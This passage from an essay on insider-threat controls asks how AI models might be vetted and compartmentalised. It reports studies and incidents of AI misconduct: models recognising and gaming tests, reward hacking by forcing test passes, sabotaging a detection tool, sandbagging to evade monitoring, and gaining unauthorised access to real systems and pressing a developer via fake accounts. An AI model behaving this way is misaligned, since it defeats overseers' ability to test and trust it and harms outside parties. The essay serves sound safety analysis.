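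For another 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses did it 26 percent of the time. Errors were less likely in the double-checked doses, with an odds ratio of 0.71 and a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.95. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a dose needs it, or perhaps the nurses who volunteer for extra checks are more careful in general. Double-checking also takes a lot of time, an average of 6.4 minutes per check, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

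Nurses have understandable reasons for using primed checking as a shortcut. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, found that the practice developed to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. Staff were short of time, and many saw no point in repeating a calculation for a patient they knew. One said of a dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." She was probably correct nearly every time, which makes the habit so hard to break.

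Staff can also perform double-checks poorly when doses are not routine. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise on giving opioids safely, nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse check the prepared medicine against the original order before looking at the first nurse's work. This takes longer than signing, but two people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake.

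### The NSA after Snowden

After Edward Snowden copied about 1.5 million documents, the NSA drew up 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives, one of which required two people for access to data centers and machine rooms. In June 2015, the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

Congress also asked for an independent audit. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) covers seven initiatives that the auditors considered especially important. They visited four sites between January and July 2016 and concluded that the agency had effectively carried out two initiatives, partly carried out two more, including two-person access, and not effectively carried out the other three. Government Executive (2017) reported on the audit after a redacted version came out in response to a Freedom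 of Information request.

At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the rooms that the two-person rule was meant to protect. A two-person rule at the door does little to stop someone already inside from opening a rack while a colleague is looking elsewhere. The NSA also had no guidance on managing keys, and if nobody keeps track of them, one person may end up with two.

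The agency had trouble counting the users with special privileges whom it meant to control. Before the leak, it had listed them in a manual spreadsheet, which it could no longer produce. It reported reducing their number, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the number had risen steadily once people began to re-enroll. Nobody can calculate k, as defined earlier, for a task without knowing who holds the permissions.

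NSA officials replied that they had acted quickly in an emergency and made extensive progress, and that no single measure can remove the threat from insiders. That is fair, and the audit records real improvements, such as a new system of tiered access for administrators. Outsiders can't judge how dangerous the remaining gaps were because so much of the audit is still secret. Still, the agency had ample money and technical skill and was under congressional oversight, yet three years after the leak it had only partly put two-person access in place.

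### Can more guards mean less security?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding more people does not always increase safety. The September 11 attacks had led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites, and he wrote that extra guards can backfire in three ways.

One problem is common-cause failure, which Sagan calls common-mode error, when several safeguards fail for one shared reason. His example is an aircraft with spare engines. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on one engine, that each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on a flight, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire that destroys the whole plane. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 1,000. A second engine lowers it to about 1 in 48,000, but a third raises it to about 1 in 33,000, because it adds another possible fire when the risk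 of all the engines stopping is already tiny. A guard who secretly works for the attackers is like an engine fire, and each added guard increases the chance of having one. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

Sagan's other two mechanisms are shirking and overcompensation. In shirking, people who know that a colleague is also on watch may watch less carefully. The primed checks at the children's hospital may be partly an example of this. Overcompensation is a kind of overconfidence in which an organization that feels better protected takes bigger risks.

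Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, accepted that these effects exist but doubted that they are usually strong enough to matter. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that the results of Sagan's model of shirking depend heavily on how it reduces guards' effectiveness as more join. Sagan starts with a lone guard who is 75 percent effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joins. Bunn instead multiplies it by 0.85, or by 0.95 if shirking is mild. The table applies these rules to forces of different sizes, on the assumption that a force fails only if all its guards fail.

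| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are worth nothing, which is hard to believe of the many sites that employ more than six. Bunn's multipliers seem more realistic, but he acknowledged that he had no data for them either. He proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with equipment similar to laser tag.

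Bunn also argued that a larger guard force can help against traitors. A very small force may not have enough people to enforce a two-person rule on every critical task. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. One traitor among five defenders could decide a fight against three attackers, but one among 20 probably could not. Reinforcements could also make each guard more effective, because guards who expect to lose may run away.

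A later simulation, described in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008), supported a position between the two. It modeled an organization that hires more guards whenever people feel unsafe. Common-cause failure made security fall after an initial rise, largely because the organization hired guards faster than it increased its capacity to supervise them. Shirking wasted effort and made that problem worse, while overcompensation did not cause a reversal by itself. Because the model includes no real attacks, it can show that Sagan's argument is coherent but not how often such reversals happen.

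Bunn and Sagan eventually wrote a guide to insider threats together, and it includes a point from each side of the earlier dispute. They advise managers not to assume that more guards will bring more security, but also not to rely on any single safeguard. They cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they examined without detection, in about five minutes on average. Bunn and Sagan want nuclear sites to assume that a small group of insiders might work together, and to set up red teams to look for ways such a group could steal the material.

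## Can an AI model be vetted for one role?

Governments vet people before relying on need-to-know rules or a second key, and the kitchen equipment wholesaler could try to vet a copy of a model before letting it queue payments. The copy has no debts to investigate or former neighbors to interview, but a tester can test it in ways that no employer could test a clerk.

### What carries over from personnel security

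In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer asked how much of the existing practice of guarding against human insiders would work on AI systems. Martin once headed the British agency that advises on protective security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They thought security staff and AI experts badly needed each other, since most security staff were not thinking about AI and most AI experts were not thinking about insiders.

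They separate measures that an organization takes before trusting someone, such as checking for a criminal record, from those it takes afterward, such as monitoring. Governance and workplace culture support both. They concede that none of the usual checks on applicants has a direct equivalent for an AI system, and suggest analogies instead. The last column of the table adds reasons for caution.

| Check on a person | Nearest equivalent for a model | Difficulty |
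|---|---|---|
| Résumé | Model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results | The developer is describing its own product |
| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which a public body could keep | A new version may not deserve the old version's record |
| Nationality | The place where developers designed and trained the model | It says little about any particular job |
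| Criminal associates or large debts | The training data, and the values that developers instill later | These shape a model but put no pressure on it |
| Psychological assessment | Personality tests for models | Results are patchy, and a model's "personality" depends heavily on its instructions |

Monitoring carries over more easily. Companies already run software that looks for odd behavior by computer users, and it can monitor an agent too. Most known human insiders turned against their employers only after joining, and Martin and Mercer describe how a model could also become a threat after deployment. Well-meaning developers might revise its instructions repeatedly until they no longer work as intended, or an outsider might covertly give it a malicious instruction.

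Martin and Mercer use four dimensions to judge whether a person deserves trust: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They find that the last three translate reasonably well to AI systems, but that benign intentions are "less clear-cut" because it is uncertain what a model's intentions would be. That complicates vetting a model, since vetting is largely about intentions.

Consistency may also carry over from people to AI models less well than they suggest. A person who is reliable at work is usually somewhat reliable elsewhere. A model can behave almost identically in a thousand repetitions of one task and then quite differently when somebody rewords the instructions. The wholesaler mainly needs consistency on the repeated task, though even an accounts clerk meets situations that nobody planned for.

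In June 2026, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues took the comparison to the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They point out that the Pentagon's AI platform has had more than 1.3 million users and that models now run on classified networks. But most federal rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, so a model that reads the same documents as a cleared analyst may fall outside them.

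The memorandum recommends that the government adapt its adjudicative guidelines and continuous vetting to AI models. At a minimum, agencies would test each model adversarially under its intended conditions of use, monitor it continuously, and keep controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. They would also define in advance which behavior disqualifies a model from access.

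This approach is closer to the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program than to an ordinary clearance. A clearance applies the whole-person concept and leaves access for a particular job to be decided by need-to-know, whereas Apollo's testers would start with the job. The Personnel Reliability Program seems the better precedent to copy. But Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Many copies of a model can work at once, and an investigator can restart a model from an earlier point, neither of which is possible with a human spy.

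### Rewinding the applicant

Testers routinely restart models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 test sessions that the company ran on the model, based on about 2,100 written scenarios. (Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, releases this one as Fable 5.1 for general use and as Mythos 5.1, with the same weights but fewer safeguards, for vetted customers.) In each session, a second model, the investigator, sets up a situation, plays the people in it and makes up the results of any tools. It can rewind the conversation and try something else. A third model scores the tested model's behavior on several dozen measures, such as whether it ignored explicit limits or bypassed a step that needed human approval.

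To learn how a model responds to twelve different bribes, an employer can offer each one to a fresh copy that has no memory of the others. A human applicant would remember the first bribe, which could affect how they respond to the rest. Because every copy of the model has the same weights, the results apply to all copies given the same instructions and tools, whereas a bank that vets one cashier learns almost nothing about the next.

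Testers can also inspect a model's internals to some extent. Anthropic used a tool that translates the numbers inside a model into English descriptions. In one simulated conversation, a user who had become very dependent on Mythos 5.1 talked with it over many months. The model behaved well and kept steering the user back toward friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise.

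The same tool found cases in which an early snapshot of the model made something up while representing it internally as made up. Martin and Mercer argued in 2025 that language models neither know nor care whether what they say is true. If the tool's readings are right, a tester may sometimes be able to use it to tell a lie from a mistake, which a polygraph does poorly with people.

This is still far from a positive test for allegiance, which ODNI says does not exist for humans. The tool is itself a trained system whose descriptions may be wrong. Anthropic applied it mostly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so it did more to explain suspicious conduct than to find a model hiding its intentions well.

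### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the wholesaler gives copies of a model 3,000 test invoices. Some contain traps, such as an email asking the clerk to send a real supplier's money to a new bank account. The copies make no serious mistake. How low must the failure rate be?

If the model fails in a fraction p of such cases, and the trials are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

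(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001.

The firm can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, a limit estimated by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. No human clerk starts a job with evidence this good. But a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 failures in a million actions, and a busy agent can reach a million actions quickly. To lower the limit to one in a million, the firm would need about three million clean trials.

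Some serious failures are so rare that testing can miss them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). If each incident took up one transcript, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, a tester who ran 3,000 such trials would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing even one incident.

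In August Anthropic identified a fourth incident, in transcripts that its first scan had missed. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million would be the wrong rate for anyone planning to use the model for cybersecurity, because all four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

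The limit of 0.1 percent likewise applies only to the kind of work that the trials sampled, so three thousand clean invoices would not show how a model behaves in a cybersecurity test. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its usual cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

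### When a model recognizes the test

The arithmetic also holds only if the model would treat a real invoice as it treated the test ones. People behave better when an inspector is present, and models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested.

In 2025, testers were already worried that models could recognize tests. Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to the model recognizing the tests, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic said it withheld full results from one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp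 performance* (2026).

The most recent figures are in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, an investigator with access to the model's internals judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this shape a real choice. The share was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. An earlier figure of about 29 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, in hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, isn't comparable because it counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

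cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not say in which direction these choices changed, or by how much. It could be either. Among the internal readings from Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model recognized a test and behaved well. In others it recognized a test and took the unauthorized action anyway, perhaps because a fake environment contains nobody to harm.

A small experiment suggests how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment where cheating was easy. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. That sentence cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 percent to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very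 tentative. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behavior for Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model whose internals largely distinguished tests from real use. But if the result for Fable 5.2 holds up, a tester who made the test obvious would have underestimated its cheating in that environment almost fivefold.

The wholesaler can roughly estimate the effect of this. Suppose the model treated 43 percent of the 3,000 invoices as tests and behaved well on those only for that reason. Only the other 1,710 would then be informative, and the limit would rise from 0.1 to about 0.18 percent, which is tolerable. But if the model recognized all 3,000 as tests, the firm would have learned only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

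Reading a model's reasoning helps with vetting, though less than it used to. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected.

Realistic tests are easier to build when a model is vetted for one role. Contrived scenarios about blackmail or rogue laboratories can look artificial, and Anthropic lists lack of realism among the blind spots of its own audit, along with very long tasks, teams of agents and languages other than English. An accounts office can replay last year's invoices with a few details changed. Such a test is narrow, but it closely resembles the office's ordinary work.

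### New versions

A cleared employee is recognizably the same person from year to year, and continuous vetting looks for slow changes such as mounting debts. A model's weights stay the same until its operator replaces them, which may change all of the model's behavior in an afternoon.

Behavior sometimes improves from one model to the next. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after first publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

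Other updates are mixed. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. A firm that had cleared Opus 5 to pay suppliers and switched to Mythos 5.1 for its better coding scores would have reason to recheck how the new model handles emails claiming that the boss has already approved a payment.

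It would be sensible to treat each version as a new applicant. Retesting is much easier with a model than with a person, because the firm can keep its 3,000 invoices and test the new version on them overnight. The firm should also retest a copy after major changes to its instructions or tools, since the original trials did not cover them.

### Does misconduct spread?

Adjudicators assume that a person's misconduct in one role bears on whether to trust them in another, as they did with the contractor who had mishandled medical files. An accounts office would need to know whether the same is true of a model that writes dishonest code. The evidence on this question is in some ways better for models than for people, because experimenters can make a model worse in one respect and then see what else changes.

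In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model ordinary open-ended questions, for instance about its wishes or a boring afternoon. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including suggestions that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

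Two variations are especially useful for thinking about roles. In the first, the training code was just as insecure, but the user had requested it for a computer security class, and hardly any misconduct followed. The faulty code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misconduct, which apparently spread from something about harming an unsuspecting user.

In the second variation, the model wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Afterward, it gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

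These models had learned from examples that researchers wrote for the purpose. In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, showed a similar spread from a fault that can arise in ordinary training. The fault was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training in a way the developers did not intend. For instance, a model might make a testing program exit early and record a pass. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks could work.

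As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. It cooperated with malicious characters and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, it tried in 12 percent of runs to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. They then gave it standard safety training based on chat conversations. Afterward, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

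As in the security class, context mattered. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable there, it still cheated, but the spread to other misconduct shrank by 75 to 90 percent.

Later work suggests why a narrow fault spreads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern inside misaligned models that corresponded to a toxic character. A model's answers got worse when they strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise stay the same, and succeeded only by adding a penalty for changes outside medicine. Without the penalty, the model learned a general solution, roughly "be harmful", which was simpler to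 learn and more stable than the narrow one.

Anthropic, a commercial developer, saw a smaller spread of this kind in 2026. A few of the computer tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and so rewarded guessing. Anthropic then tested its models on other desktop tasks with a login wall, in environments that had not shown this fault. Every model tried to guess or find credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted something more serious in about 20 percent of its runs. Yet in a fixed set of older training environments, a classifier that flagged only clear misuse of credentials never flagged Mythos 5.1. Some of the difference must be due to opportunity, since a model can't guess a password when no password is required.

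### What a record in one role is worth in another

These experiments suggest that a model's bad conduct in one role is a reason to distrust it in every role, but its good conduct in one role is only weak evidence that it can be trusted in others.

The wholesaler is considering a model for payments but has seen it only in coding. Suppose that 85 percent of candidate models are sound in both jobs, 5 percent are bad in both, 5 percent are bad only in payments and 5 percent are bad only in coding. A model misbehaves in 1 percent of trials in a job where it is bad, and never in a job where it is sound.

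| Kind of model | Before any trials | After 3,000 clean coding trials | After one failure in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in both jobs | 85% | 94.4% | 0% |
| Bad in both | 5% | almost 0% | 50% |
| Bad only in payments | 5% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Bad only in coding | 5% | almost 0% | 50% |
| **Chance it is bad in payments** | **10%** | **5.6%** | **50%** |

One failure in coding raises the chance of trouble in payments fivefold, while 3,000 successes in coding lower it by less than half. A few hundred trials on invoices would help more than another million on coding, which would hardly help because they can never expose a model that is bad only in payments.

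The size of the asymmetry depends on the assumed shares. If narrow faults usually spread, as Soligo and colleagues' results imply, models that are bad in both jobs should outnumber those that are bad only in coding, and a coding failure is stronger evidence against a model than the table shows. Models that are bad in only one setting also exist, at least in the laboratory. Betley and colleagues trained one to behave badly only when given a trigger phrase, and MacDiarmid and colleagues unintentionally produced one through safety training that used only chats.

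But the experiments mostly show that *training* a model to misbehave makes it worse in general. Seeing a finished model misbehave is weaker evidence of a general problem, because the cause may be specific to one kind of task. A model that guesses passwords because a few faulty training tasks rewarded it may be no more inclined than competing models to invent a supplier. The security-class variation also shows that what an act means in its context matters, so a model that breaks into a computer because its instructions permit it has not shown bad character by doing so. After one failure, the wholesaler should therefore investigate and run new trials in every role the model holds, but it need not ban the model permanently, especially as the next version may behave differently.

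### Can good character spread too?

If a harmful character learned from insecure code can affect answers unrelated to code, such as those about a boring afternoon, perhaps a good character can spread just as widely. Developers could then place some trust in a model in a role they had never tested, much as an employer expects an honest pharmacist to report her expenses honestly.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models using roughly one principle, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle did not mention it. More detailed rules still gave better control over particular harms. Wang and colleagues found that training an emergently misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

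*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, reports a related effect at an earlier stage of training. The researchers added many documents about well-behaved AI systems to the text from which models first learn language. The rate of misaligned choices on their tests fell from 45 percent to 9 percent, and part of the benefit survived later training. The models were fairly small, and they were answering questions about what they would do, which is easier than behaving well through a long day of work with real tools.

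MacDiarmid and colleagues found that good conduct learned in chats did not fully extend to work as an agent, but that more varied safety training helped. Good character may therefore carry over best to situations like those in which a model learned it. This gives developers a reason to train models in many settings, and deployers a reason to keep testing them in the settings where they are used.

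It is also hard to tell whether a model has good character or is just good at taking tests. In the UK AISI's cyber tests, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

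## Can need-to-know be enforced on an AI model?

Testing cannot establish that a model will behave well in every situation, so an institution has as much reason to limit what a model knows as what a cleared employee knows. It limits an employee's knowledge by controlling which files he reads. A model holds information in its weights, which every copy shares, and in its context, which can differ for each copy. A kitchen equipment wholesaler can keep personnel files from the copy that works as a clerk by leaving them out of its context. But if the model had been trained on those files, every copy would carry traces of them, including the one that answers customers' questions.

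### Training on secrets

In 2026, the Pentagon discussed letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. This training would put secrets into the models' weights, whereas models could previously read classified data but not learn from it. It would take place in accredited data centers, on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to try the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

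A model trained on old battlefield assessments might give more accurate and detailed answers about similar situations. But Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worried that if everyone in the department used one model, staff could get secrets from it that their clearances did not cover. He was less worried about the public, who would have no access to a military model.

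Under the Bell-LaPadula rule, a model trained on both the Top Secret report about a satellite's camera and the Secret study of tracking submarines would need the label Top Secret, {SATELLITE, SUBMARINE}. Ruth lacks the submarine compartment and Daniel lacks the Top Secret level, so neither could ask the model anything, even about documents they are already allowed to read. If an agency trained one model on all its secrets and followed the rule strictly, almost nobody could use the model.

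The department has since brought in more models, signing agreements on May 1, 2026, with seven companies to run their systems on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September, "military-tuned" models were in early deployment (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That phrase does not show whether the training plan went ahead, since a company can tune a model for military work on unclassified manuals.

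### Letting the model look things up

The alternative is to keep secrets out of the weights and show each copy only what its current user may see. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, an article for Fortune, explains it with an intelligence analyst who covers Iraq and wants the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. The system works roughly as follows:

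1. Software converts the agency's files to text and sorts them into separate libraries. Each library has an index based on meaning, so that a search for "warships" can also find "destroyers".
2. The analyst logs in and types her question, and the system checks which libraries she may use.
3. It searches only those libraries and picks out the passages closest to her question.
4. It puts the passages and the question into the context of a commercial model running on secure servers.
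5. The model writes an answer based on them.
6. When the session ends, the system erases it and does not keep it for later training.

If the analyst asks about Chinese military technology, the search returns nothing. The model was not trained on reports about that subject either, so it cannot reveal their contents.

Most of German's sources sell parts of such systems. Brian Raymond, the former CIA analyst behind the Iraq example, runs a company that prepares files for the libraries. Another executive said he wouldn't deploy an AI without one of his own products or a competitor's. The article gives no figures on how often these systems leak. But the basic claim doesn't depend on the vendors' word, because a model cannot copy out a report that was in neither its training data nor its context. (It might still guess what the report says, which is a separate problem.)

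The permission check has to come before the model reads anything. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) observes that language models often use all the information available to them and have no built-in way to recognize who may see what. A system that fetched every relevant file and told the model not to discuss China would rely on the model's discretion. In *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues tried to control access through a model's instructions and found that this didn't work.

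Retrieval also restricts access only as well as the permissions that people have set. Chelsea Manning had permission to open the cable from Iceland, so retrieval would have helped her find it faster. Many employees can open files that they have never come across. A good search tool removes this accidental protection, so an institution should check who can open what before installing one.

A copy that works this way learns only from the passages the search returns, whereas training on a whole archive might teach a model patterns that no single passage contains. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, now at a think tank, called the choice a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." But a model given too little can't do its job. Some researchers have therefore tried to build compartments into the model's weights.

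### A thousand models or ten modules

Suppose an agency has ten compartments and wants every user to have a model trained on exactly what that user may read. Each compartment is either in or out of a user's access, so the number of possible combinations, leaving out the empty one, is

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023.

Each combination of compartments could need its own model. Many combinations would have no users, but an eleventh compartment would still roughly double the maximum number of models. Training so many would be expensive, and *DOMBA*, a proposal for models with access controls, warns that training a separate model for each access level may produce poor ones because each has little data to learn from.

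It takes less compute to train one shared model on unrestricted material and then add a small module for each compartment. A module is a set of extra numbers that changes the model's output while the original weights stay fixed. Ten compartments need ten modules. When Ruth logs in, the system switches on the satellite module and leaves the submarine module off, so it doesn't affect her answers.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-0.1-7B. They asked questions on one subject as a user with access to it, then as a user with access only to a different subject. On a set of short factual questions divided into ten subjects, accuracy was up to about 50 percentage points higher for the user with access to the subject being asked about.

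The method works less well for someone like Daniel, who belongs to two compartments. When the researchers switched on several modules together, the modules interfered with one another, and performance collapsed with more than two. Merging modules in advance held up better for larger groups but also got worse with each addition. Training a new module for each combination worked best, but there are 1,023 combinations. With two subjects open, Llama scored 59 points higher with the right access than with the wrong access if the pair had its own module, 20 points higher if the researchers switched on two modules, and 18 points higher if they merged them. The lower figures reflect lost performance more than leaks, since an auditor could still usually tell which subjects were open.

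In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) reduced this interference by building the modules during the model's original training. They used gradient routing, in which a label on each batch of text determines which of the model's numbers that batch may change. A batch on virology always changes the virology module but changes the shared part of the network only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about viruses therefore ends up in the virology module, which an operator can later leave out.

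They first tried this on tiny models trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the compartments. They scored each model against an ordinary one trained on everything:

score = training the ordinary model needs to do equally well ÷ its full training.

A model that scores 0.77 on a topic predicts text about it as well as the ordinary model does after 77 percent of its training. Scores should be high for permitted topics and low for withheld ones. The last column of the table shows scores after the researchers gave each model a little extra training on the withheld topics, as someone who had stolen the weights might do.

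| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, each trained on filtered text | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Modules built in by gradient routing | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Modules added after the main training | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning, which tries to remove topics from a finished model | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

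Models that had never seen a withheld topic still scored 0.78 on it, because children's stories are so similar. Against that baseline, gradient routing leaked no more than separate models would, and its general performance was only slightly lower. Unlearning seemed passable until 128 examples per topic restored nearly all the removed knowledge. An agency that trained a model on a secret by mistake could not rely on unlearning to remove it.

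The researchers could trade secrecy against performance by changing how often a compartment's text altered the shared part of the network. When it never did, the score was 0.69 on withheld topics but only 0.88 on permitted ones. When it always did, those scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04.

In later tests with subjects such as virology and nuclear physics, separation improved as the models grew, up to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Turning on all the modules together did not weaken the virology module, though it did weaken modules added after the main training. Gradient routing also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the text unlabeled, it scored 0.60 on withheld subjects (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had let the unlabeled text through. This could matter a great deal in practice, since no agency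 labels its files perfectly. But Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, kept a single set of weights and turned down selected parts for each user. The restrictions looked effective on the questions used to choose them. On new questions, the loss of ability in the restricted subjects shrank by half or more, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed. Restrictions generally still worked when combined, but some that were harmless separately could together damage the model's general performance. Ordinary compartments don't have this side effect, since removing SUBMARINE from Daniel's label does not reduce his ability to understand material about satellites.

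Some designs rely on a password or signal to identify the user. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes modules that open only with the right key, which significantly reduced leaks of personal information to users without one. The modules don't protect against a stolen key or an authorized person who misuses a valid one. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues train a model to produce sensitive information only when a query contains a subtle signal that the user has permission. That information stays in the model's weights for every user, and only the model's learned behavior protects it.

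### Clues that add up

Access rules usually apply to documents, but a model may be able to infer a secret from documents that don't contain it. Suppose a navy classifies the date on which a submarine will leave port. A copy of an AI model that is allowed to read only unclassified records finds that the base kitchen has ordered ninety days of frozen food for one crew, and that the crew's dentist has moved all its checkups to this week. Together, these records suggest that the submarine is about to leave.

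People can make such inferences too, which is why American rules allow officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts. But a copy can read thousands of these records in an afternoon, while an analyst might come across one by chance. It can also draw on general knowledge in its weights, such as how long a submarine normally stays at sea.

Officials can restrict dangerous combinations of records, but only the ones they think of. They can also have someone review the answers from a copy of the model, but the reviewer has to know the secret to recognize it. Giving each copy less to read is more reliable, though it carries the familiar risk of withholding something that turns out to matter.

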